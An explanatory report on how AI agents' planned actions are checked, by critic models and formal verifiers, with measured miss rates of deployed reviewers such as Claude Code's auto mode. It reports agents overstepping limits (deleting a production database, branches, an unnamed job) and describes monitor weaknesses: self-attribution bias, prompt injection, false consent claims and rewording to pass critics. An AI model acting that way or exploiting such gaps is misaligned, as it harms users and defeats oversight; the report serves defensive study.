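# Learned review and formal verification of AI agents' action plans

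## What does it mean to check an agent's plan for safety?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that can run commands, change records, send messages and move money. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Checking an agent's plan for safety means deciding whether its proposed actions are acceptable, preferably while someone can still stop them.

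Developers check an agent's plan for safety in two main ways. They can give the plan to a second language model, called a critic, which reads and judges it. Or they can use a formal checker, a program that decides by logic whether the plan satisfies a specification, which is a set of rules written in a precise notation. According to *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), critics are easy to deploy but offer no formal guarantee, while checks against a specification give stronger guarantees but require someone to write the specification first.

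### Actions, plans and traces

An action is one step that reads or changes the world, usually a call to a tool with particular arguments, such as a refund of $40 on a given order. The planner is the model that proposes the actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) separates actions that inspect the world from actions that change it. In its experiments, an agent had to use tools to reach a goal, and any action that was impossible in the current state ended the attempt. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most of the failed attempts ended with an impossible action.

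A plan is a finite sequence of actions that an agent proposes to carry out. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) writes it as π = (a₁, …, aₙ) and attaches to each action the state in which it would run, because the same action can be fine in one state and forbidden in another. Some agents write out the whole plan before they start. Others choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so the full plan exists only when the run is over.

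A trace records each tool the agent has called so far in a run, along with the arguments and the result. The word also covers the record a plan would produce if the agent carried it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that a run can reach its goal after an illegal step, so checking only the final state is not enough.

A single example will serve for all the kinds of check. An online shop has an agent that handles refunds. It can verify a customer's identity, read orders, issue refunds and send messages, and the company imposes three rules on it:

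- Verify the customer's identity before reading orders or refunding.
- Refund at most $500 per customer per day without a manager's approval.
- Send no customer data outside the company.

A rule here is a requirement precise enough for a formal checker to decide whether a plan meets it. The specification is the full set of rules together with a model of what each action does. The identity rule concerns the order of actions and the refund limit concerns a running total, so whether a refund of $180 is allowed depends on what came before it. Checking an agent's actions typically requires this kind of history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who hides instructions in a message or on a website, causing an agent that reads them to make a series of tool calls that are harmful together, though each looks ordinary.

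### Actions that nobody can undo

Most software mistakes do little harm because someone can reverse them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by how fully they can be reversed. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file can be undone exactly by deleting it. An agent can compensate for booking a ticket by cancelling it, but a cancellation fee may prevent it from fully restoring the earlier state. Settling a payment or deleting unique data without a backup is irreversible, however good the planner is.

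*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for true restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A mistaken refund fails the second condition once getting the money back depends on the customer.

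Zhai and colleagues list a sent email among the actions an agent can compensate for, by sending a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi classify any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter view seems right for the refund agent's third rule, because a correction does not undo the disclosure of a customer's address.

Restoring even a good backup can do damage. In every case Waghmare and Sufi tried, reversing an agent's edit by restoring the whole earlier file also erased what a colleague had added since.

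Anthropic found that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. This figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, it looked at them one at a time, and the traffic came from a single provider. Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of calls and labelled 115 of 536 (21.5%) irreversible. Those are draft labels. When one of the two reviewed 148 tools again with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched, and most of the others moved to a more severe class. Agents seem to take irreversible actions rarely, but they often have access to tools that can.

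An agent can do serious damage with a single call. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and the hosting service did not require confirmation. After such a deletion, recovery depends on whether someone else has another copy.

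### Before, during and after a run

A check can come at three moments, which Dantas and colleagues use to sort the literature.

The earliest check happens before the run starts and covers the whole plan, so the agent can revise a bad plan before acting on it. This requires a complete plan, and most methods of this kind need a finite workflow laid out in advance. The workflow can still include branches. In work by He and colleagues, the planner writes a graph whose branches depend on what the tools return, and a verifier examines every path through it. In one of their examples, the plan looks up an airline reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan before any tool runs, because airline policy also requires a check that the customer has not already flown, and no branch includes one.

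A check can also act as a gate, which every action must pass just before it runs. The gate in He and colleagues' system adds the proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if the longer trace would break a rule. Gates suit agents that decide as they go. But a gate cannot check actions that the agent has not yet proposed, so it may let an agent cancel a traveller's old booking and then block the purchase of the new one, leaving the traveller without a booking.

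Checking the record after a run cannot prevent harm the run did, but it is useful for auditing, learning from mistakes and comparing checkers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays recorded runs so that several policies and monitors face exactly the same behaviour. The weakness of replay is that a recorded agent cannot react when a checker refuses an action. Waghmare and Sufi, who also used recorded runs, note that a real refusal might have changed everything after it.

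Critics and formal checkers can each work at any of these moments, and a system may check more than once. He and colleagues verify the plan and then check every call, partly because the agent carrying out the plan may depart from it.

### Misses, false blocks and soundness

A violation is an action or plan that breaks a requirement, even if no written rule states it. A miss occurs when a check lets a violation through, and a false block occurs when it stops an acceptable action.

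Judging a critic requires knowing both rates and how rare violations are. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are violations, and a critic stops 8 of the violations along with 20 acceptable actions. Its miss rate is 20% and its false block rate is only about 2%, but 20 of its 28 interventions are mistaken. A person who has to review all 28 may soon stop reading them carefully.

Formal checkers, by contrast, are meant to be sound, which means they never pass a plan that breaks their rules, provided their model of the actions is right. A gate is sound if, whenever the trace so far satisfies the specification and the gate allows a tool call, the trace still satisfies the specification with that call added. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) contains a proof of this property for one system. If the initial trace complies, applying the property at each step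 shows that every later trace does too.

The guarantee is no better than the specification. If the specification describes a refund tool that takes dollars and the real tool takes cents, a proof about the $500 limit doesn't apply to the real tool. To guard against this, He and colleagues compare each result with the tool's declared behaviour. If the two don't match, they abort the run because they can no longer trust the earlier verification.

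Soundness also puts no limit on false blocks, since a gate that blocks every action of the refund agent is sound. Schneider observed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces any looser one, and that the extreme case is a policy that forbids the system from doing anything.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists define "safety" more narrowly, which makes this problem precise. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave both their standard formal definitions. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever), and a property P as the set of executions that satisfy it.

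P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P goes wrong at some definite point. After some number i of states, no continuation can repair it:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ, and β for any infinite continuation. So a finite trace is enough to show a violation. If the refund agent reads an order before it has verified the customer, the trace up to that point proves the violation, whatever the agent does later.

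P is a liveness property if no finite beginning α rules it out, because some continuation would still satisfy it:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

"Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, the refund might still come, so no finite trace violates the property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A company's full requirements for its refund agent will usually include both kinds.

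This distinction limits what a gate can enforce. Schneider showed that a mechanism which only watches a system's steps, and halts the system when it is about to break a policy, can enforce only safety properties. It has no information about the future, so it cannot establish that a required event will never happen. This limit does not apply to tools that analyse a whole program before it runs, which a check of a complete plan resembles. Adding a deadline also helps, because it turns the liveness property "eventually refund" into the safety property "refund within two days". If no refund has been made after two days, the trace shows the breach.

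The rule about customer data is a safety property if it bans outgoing messages that contain a customer's name, address or order, but not if it bans any leak of information. Whether a message leaks information depends on what the agent would have sent had the data been different, which can't be determined from a single trace. Schneider notes that monitors handle such policies by enforcing a stricter one, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file. For the refund agent, a ban on all outside messages after reading an order would prevent leaks of order data by message. It would also stop the agent from asking a courier to collect a parcel, even if the request contained no customer data.

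*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is safe but useless. A company's travel manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops has broken neither rule, but the employee has no ticket. *MENTOR* therefore adds a requirement that the booking succeed before the run ends, and its system blocks the agent from declaring itself finished until then. Preventing the agent from finishing does not produce a ticket, so the system also has to advise the agent which call would bring the booking closer.

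The usual measure of both safety and task completion is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without a violation. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and so does one that completes every task but breaks a rule each time.

### Two plans for the refund agent

In Plan A, the agent verifies the customer and reads the customer's orders. It then makes three refunds on the same day, of $180, $190 and $160, without asking a manager. Each refund is under $500, but together they come to $530.

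In Plan B, the agent obeys all three rules, but it refunds an order that the customer never complained about.

The company wants to block both plans. It could put a critic, a formal checker, or both in front of the refund tool. Which would catch Plan A, and which would catch Plan B?

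## How can one model be set to review another model's proposed actions?

In a rough outline of a critic for the refund agent, a program would intercept each refund the planner proposes, put it into a prompt with some background, and ask a language model whether the refund should go ahead. The program would then run or stop the refund according to the answer.

What that prompt contains limits which bad plans the critic can catch. If the critic receives only the last refund in Plan A, $160 to a verified customer, it cannot detect that this refund brings the day's total to $530. If it receives the refunds but not the customer's messages, it cannot detect that the customer in Plan B never complained about the order. Developers also have to choose which model reviews the plans and what happens after an objection.

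### Self-critique or a separate critic

The simplest arrangement is self-critique, in which the planner proposes an action and then answers a question about whether the action is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how well this works with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model rated the same action when it appeared in the model's own earlier turn of the conversation and when the user supplied it in a fresh conversation.

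Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In a test on code patches, the researchers measured how often models rated a working patch above a broken one (the AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). It was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an attacker's planted instructions.

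Telling a model outright that it had written the action made little difference. The bias came from the action's place in the conversation, and it was strongest for actions the model had itself just generated. Developers usually test critics on a fixed set of actions from other sources, where the bias is weak or absent, so a self-critic may perform worse in deployment than it did in testing. Letting the models reason more did not reliably help.

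The developer can easily remedy this bias by starting the critic in a fresh conversation, even if the same model serves as planner and critic. But a second copy of the model will still have the same gaps in knowledge, which is a reason to prefer a different model. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

### Reviewing a whole plan

When the planner writes out its plan in advance, a critic can read the entire sequence and send it back for changes. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, studied this loop on plans for household robots. They took 100 episodes from TEACh, a dataset of people operating a simulated robot through chores such as making coffee, and labelled 1,408 actions by hand. One model, the Judge, criticised each sequence and another, the Planner,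 rewrote it:

1. The Judge receives the goal and the list of actions.
2. It comments on every line. It marks an action REMOVE if the action is redundant, irrelevant or contradictory, and gives a reason. At the end it lists any steps that are MISSING.
3. The Planner applies these criticisms and produces a new sequence.
4. The Judge reviews the new sequence. The loop ends when the Judge has no more objections, or after five rounds.

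In one coffee-making episode, for instance, the person had picked up a potato, and the Judge marked that action for removal.

Hariharan and colleagues describe the loop as a process that shrinks the number of errors. If N_k is the number of errors after round k, they expect that

E[N_{k+1}] ≤ (1 − δ) E[N_k]

for some δ > 0. With δ = ½, a plan with eight errors would have on average at most four after one round and one after three. But this is an assumption about the two models. A Judge that objects to good steps can lead the Planner to delete them, which adds errors.

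The study reports recall (the share of errors that the Judge flagged) and precision (the share of its flags that were correct). Recall is 100% minus the miss rate. The critic in the earlier 1,000-action example has 80% recall but only 29% precision. The ranges in the table cover four choices of Planner.

| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, in the loop | Precision, in the loop |
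|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Rule-based baseline | 22% | 71% | – | – |

The study's headline figures are recall of up to 90% and precision of up to 100%, but no single Judge achieved both. GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall in a pairing where one flag in five was wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 did best overall, with 89% recall and 99% precision when it played both roles. Repeating the review improved Gemini's results considerably but did not improve DeepSeek's.

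Hariharan and colleagues found that 62% of sequences had reached their final form after one round, 89% after two and 96.5% after three. A sequence can still contain errors in its final form if the Judge overlooks them.

The study's weak point is its ground truth. People labeled by hand which actions were necessary, and the researchers acknowledge that these labels are subjective and may be inconsistent. Small differences between Judges may therefore reflect the annotators' preferences. Most of the errors were also unnecessary or missing steps, and none of the plans were written to deceive the Judge, so a recall of 90% here is not evidence that a critic would stop 90% of harmful refunds.

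The kinds of mistake probably carry over better than the rates. Judges missed problems that depended on steps far apart, such as an object picked up early and used much later. They also flagged legitimate repetition. When a person setting a table picked up a second plate, a Judge mistook this for a redundant copy of the first action. A Judge could make both kinds of mistake on Plan A, because its three refunds look alike and only their sum is wrong.

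### Reviewing one action at a time

For agents that decide as they go, the critic reviews proposed actions before they run and can block them. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, for example, use a model to review a coding agent's actions in this way.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that can take either a finished run or a candidate action together with the user's request, the available tools and everything the agent has done so far. Its output separates whether a risk is present from whether the agent's behaviour is unsafe. For example, a customer's message may contain planted instructions, but if the agent ignores them and makes the refund the customer is owed, there is no reason to block the refund.

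*DreamGuard* (2026) also addresses hazards that arise from several actions together. Its guard can pass an action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps. The guard is meant to intervene at the earliest step that would cause the harm. In Plan A that is the third refund, because the first two total $370 and break no rule.

### What happens after an objection

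A critic that can only veto tends to make an agent safer but less useful. *ATHENA* (Sadhu, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect even with an early critic that suggested alternatives. The critic, GPT-4-Turbo, checked the planner's stated reasoning and proposed action at every step, and prompted the planner for a safer action if it detected a problem. In 30 test cases with simulated tools, adding the critic raised the safety rate from 79% to 93% and cut the helpfulness rate from 48% to 17% when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the planner. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the planner, safety rose from 58% to 65% and helpfulness fell from 58% to 34%. GPT-4-Turbo also did the scoring, which might have biased the results towards its own advice, although human raters agreed with its safety scores about as well as they agreed with each other.

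More recent work trains the critic to ask for revisions. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic, called a guard, answers "proceed", "refuse" or "update". "Update" is for tasks that are partly legitimate, such as a normal request into which an attacker has inserted an extra instruction. The guard explains the problem, the planner proposes another action, and the guard checks that one too.

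In tests with four agents, the guard cut the attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised the share of tasks completed from 28.45% to 68.60%. Sun and colleagues also tested a rival guard, which turns a safety score into a yes-or-no verdict, in the same loop. On average, it let through only about 7.5% of attacks, but the agents completed only about 16% of their tasks. The two guards were trained differently, so the third answer may not account for the whole difference. A company that wants its refunds paid would probably accept a few more successful attacks in exchange for four times as many completed tasks, unless a successful attack is very costly.

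The reviewer can also refer an action to a person, which is the other alternative to a plain veto. This suits actions that depend on what somebody wants or that can't be undone, provided that the reviewer rarely blocks acceptable actions.

Systems differ in how they handle a planner that keeps proposing bad actions. The *ATHENA* critic stops the run if the planner repeats an unsafe action. Sun and colleagues cap the number of revisions and block the action once the planner reaches the cap. The Judge and Planner loop instead returns the latest plan after five rounds, even if the Judge still flags problems. That is reasonable for cleaning up a dataset, but if the loop were used to approve calls to a refund tool, it would let persistent violations through.

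A cap on retries matters because each retry gives the critic another chance to miss a violation. Suppose a critic misses a given kind of violation 10% of the time, and its errors on successive attempts are independent. If the planner proposes such a violation up to five times, the probability that the critic accepts one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real attempts are not independent, and the critic's feedback can lower this probability by leading the planner to a safe action, or raise it by leading the planner to reword the same action so that the critic accepts it.

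### Chrome's critic and its limited view

The critic that Google described in December 2025 for its Chrome browser agent is deliberately given very little information. The agent's planner, a Gemini model, has to read web pages, which exposes it to hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action after the planner has chosen it to see whether it serves the user's stated goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the action and gives the planner feedback so that it can try another. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

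The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, and no unfiltered web content. A hostile page therefore cannot influence it directly, but can still mislead the planner into proposing an action that looks reasonable from the metadata. Suppose a user asks for a T-shirt and a dishonest shop has attached a subscription to its "add to cart" button. Clicking that button matches the user's goal, and the critic has no page text that would reveal the subscription. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its job is also simpler, since it only has to approve or reject the action.

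Brave, another browser maker, chose a similar design for its agent. Its checker receives the system prompt, the user's prompt and the planner's response, but no raw web content. Brave expects this to reduce the risk of subversion without eliminating it. A hostile page could still influence the checker through the planner's response, which might repeat something the planner read there.

Besides using the critic, Chrome limits which web origins the agent can use. An origin is roughly a site's address as the browser identifies it. For each task, the design keeps one list of origins the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. The browser doesn't show the agent content from unlisted origins, and it lets data from listed origins go only to those on the second list. Chrome's first version tracked only the second list. If a page hijacks the planner and the critic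 misses it, the agent still can't act on an unrelated site where the user is logged in.

These limits depend partly on a model's judgment. The browser enforces the lists, but a variant of the critic decides whether a new origin is relevant enough to add. Two other safeguards are fixed rules, so an argument on a web page cannot change their outcome. A web address written by the model could carry private data out, so Chrome restricts such addresses to known public ones. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks.

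According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Chrome still used the metadata-only critic in August 2026. But Google gives some other critics more information. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a reviewer called Policy Guardian for the commands and file edits that Gemini runs in its workspace. Fixed rules let routine operations through quickly, and a language model compares doubtful ones with the user's request and the session history. It can suggest a safer approach, ask the user or block the command. A second reviewer, the Action Safety Agent, covers actions on websites and connected tools. It compares the exact action with the request and the steps so far.

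The extra context makes sense because whether a command that deletes forty files is acceptable depends on what the user asked for and where the files came from. Metadata about the command alone would rarely be enough to decide.

### Google's plain-language rules

Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, let a company write its own rules for a critic. The design comes from research by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

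The check takes place between the agent and the model that plans for it. When the model's response contains a tool call, a gateway intercepts the response and sends the call to a judging model. As Google Cloud explains in its documentation, the judge also receives the user's prompt, the conversation history, the list of tools and the company's rules. It then makes two checks, and the call has to pass both:

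- **The user's intent.** If the user asked for a summary of a calendar and the model proposes sending an email, the judge denies the call, even if no rule forbids it.
- **The company's rules.** If a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75 and a customer asks for $89 back, the judge denies the refund.

A denied call never reaches the agent. The gateway replaces it with a message explaining the denial, which the agent can pass on to the user.

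The judge reads the rules as written, without translation into a formal language, so they are quick to write and change, but their wording affects the result. Google Cloud advises companies to state exact limits and use the names of the tool's own parameters, because a model handles "$50" better than "reasonable" or "too expensive". A limit on a single refund hardly needs a language model, since a line of ordinary code gives the same answer every time. The judge is more useful for rules that depend on meaning, such as the intent check, which a company would struggle to write as code. That check gives the critic a fair chance of catching the unrequested refund in Plan B.

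Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* quotes Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, on the judge's reliability: "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." The same refund might pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so the system cannot be sound in the way a formal checker can. Sehrawat recommends keeping other controls in place alongside the judge and starting with a dry run, in which the judge logs its verdicts and blocks nothing. The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* tells companies to have their agents call the model without streaming.

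### Context as help and as a way in

One of Google's examples illustrates the risk of giving a critic more context. A company forbids its agent to start a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. When a user asks for the campaign to begin, the judge finds no approval in the conversation and denies the call. In a second version, the user writes that a named vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the call, although it has confirmed only that someone mentioned an approval in the conversation. Google Cloud presents this as correct behaviour, which it may be if the user is an employee whom the company trusts.

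The refund agent's user is a customer, who in Plan A could write that the manager has already agreed to exceed the daily limit. A critic that reads the conversation might treat this claim as true. Reading the planner's reasoning, as the critic in *ATHENA* does, carries a similar risk. The reasoning may show why an odd-looking action is sensible, but a bad justification may also lead the critic to approve a harmful one.

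Hiding the conversation would protect the critic from such claims, but the critic could no longer compare a refund with what the customer asked for, and it would lose its chance of catching Plan B. A company can avoid part of this dilemma by letting the critic read the customer's complaint, since only the customer knows what went wrong, but taking approvals and the day's refund total from records that neither the customer nor the planner can edit.

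## How many dangerous actions do deployed reviewing models miss?

Published miss rates for deployed critics range from under 1% to 81%, mostly because the tests use different sets of dangerous actions. The most complete figures are for two critics for coding agents, auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. In the test closest to ordinary use, from March 2026, auto mode missed 17% of a small set of dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted.

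### Which actions auto mode reviews

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. They could also turn the prompts off and work without protection. Auto mode has a critic make the decision. By November 2026, it was the default mode for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

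The critic mainly targets overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. This happened in two incidents at Anthropic, neither of which involved an attacker. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In the other, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

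An action can reach one of three tiers:

1. **Harmless or pre-approved actions** run without review. These include reading and searching files, and anything the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode ignores permissions so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. **Edits to files inside the project folder** also run without review, because developers can inspect them with version control.
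3. **Everything else** goes to the critic, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

Anthropic has since added exceptions to the second tier. Edits to certain protected files, such as the agent's own configuration, now go to the critic too.

The critic works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the critic reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. This saves computation because only the few flagged actions need the longer reasoning.

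In March the critic received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's words so that they could not sway the critic toward a bad decision, and removed tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, if an agent tries to delete job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the critic cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

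Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's words and the tool results made the critic worse at catching overeager actions. The critic missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

In later versions, the critic also reads the project's standing instructions. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the critic.

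When the critic blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user, which limits how many attempts the agent gets.

### What Anthropic measured in March 2026

Anthropic ran the critic on three sets of actions: ordinary tool calls by its own employees' agents, overeager actions from real sessions, and artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the intervals in the last column are this report's own calculations.

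| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9–30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4–7% |

The second stage makes the product usable by cutting false blocks from about one call in 12 to one in 250, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

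Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it is based on actions agents actually attempted. In most of the misses it examined, the critic identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the critic treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the critic treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one. Google's judge also has trouble judging consent when a user mentions a manager's approval. Anthropic tried rewording the critic's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

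The current rules are more explicit about which actions a request authorises. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. For some actions, the critic is no longer supposed to consider consent. For example, no user request can override its built-in rule against sending data outside. Companies can add more such rules, as well as fixed deny rules that apply before the critic reviews an action.

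### How much 52 cases can show

In a test on only 52 actions, chance can make the measured miss rate quite different from the true rate. A critic with a true miss rate of 12% could easily miss nine of 52 actions in one test and four in the next. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result. If developers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

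For a proportion p̂ measured on n independent cases, one standard method is the Wilson interval:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

Nine misses in 52 is 17.3%, which matches the published figure after rounding. Putting p̂ = 0.173 and n = 52 into the formula gives an interval from 9.4% to 29.7%. So the critic may miss one dangerous action in eleven, or nearly one in three. (Reading 17% as nine misses is an assumption. The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to any whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

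The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for how people chose the 52 actions. Each was included because an employee refused it at the time or because it was flagged afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that everybody overlooked, which may well be harder for a critic to catch too. All 52 came from Anthropic's own staff, whose requests and systems may not resemble other people's.

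A larger sample is easy to get if the cases are artificial, like the 1,000 data leaks. The interval for those leaks is narrow, but it describes the miss rate on generated leaks, which may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. Anthropic has few real cases because each one requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it.

### Auto mode compared with human approval

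Whether 17% is good depends on what would happen without the critic. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is much better than no checks and arguably worse than careful manual approval. In August it published evidence on how carefully people usually review actions before approving them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

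The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells of the table can be calculated from its totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

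Having a person check whatever the critic allows would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89% to 89.6%. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, as the right-hand column of verdicts shows. The testers should have refused about 16 if their mistakes were independent of auto mode's, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently hard for people as well.

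Fatigue explains part of the human result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the main cause, though, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The experiment probably overstates how careless developers are with their own systems, because the testers were paid and had no code of their own to lose. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same August post, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases.

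Auto mode missed 11% here and 17% in March, but the difference is weak evidence that the critic improved. These commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, while judging many of the 52 real actions required knowing what the user had meant.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

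Figures from August also show that users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections presumably concern taste or usefulness rather than safety. Still, people evidently read plans, and a company that wants real human judgment may get more of it by asking users once about the whole plan than by asking about each step.

### Auto mode under harder tests

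Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, along with advice. Anthropic strengthened the critic, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a repository is public. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate across all the attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%.

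That total includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. A separate set that Apollo had kept back is a better test. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had not seen. Apollo has a stake in this field, since Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* announces the company's own monitoring tool for coding agents.

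Two academic groups tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement, and their results are much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the exact target or the potential damage unclear. They judged each of the 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

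Part of this comes from the tiers, because more than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the critic never received. But on the 160 actions it did review, the critic still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. It blocked the other 29.7%, along with 31.9% of the acceptable actions, so on these requests a block carried almost no information about whether the action was dangerous.

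As Ji and colleagues point out, their result doesn't contradict the 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. It fits Anthropic's own account of its misses. The critic is weakest when the right decision depends on how far the user's permission extends, and their test consists of such cases. The test dates from April 2026, before the changes that Anthropic described in August.

In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a different weakness, which is that the text of a command often doesn't determine what the command will do. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but each project's build file defines it, so in another project it could delete the source code. A critic that reads only the command receives the same input in both cases.

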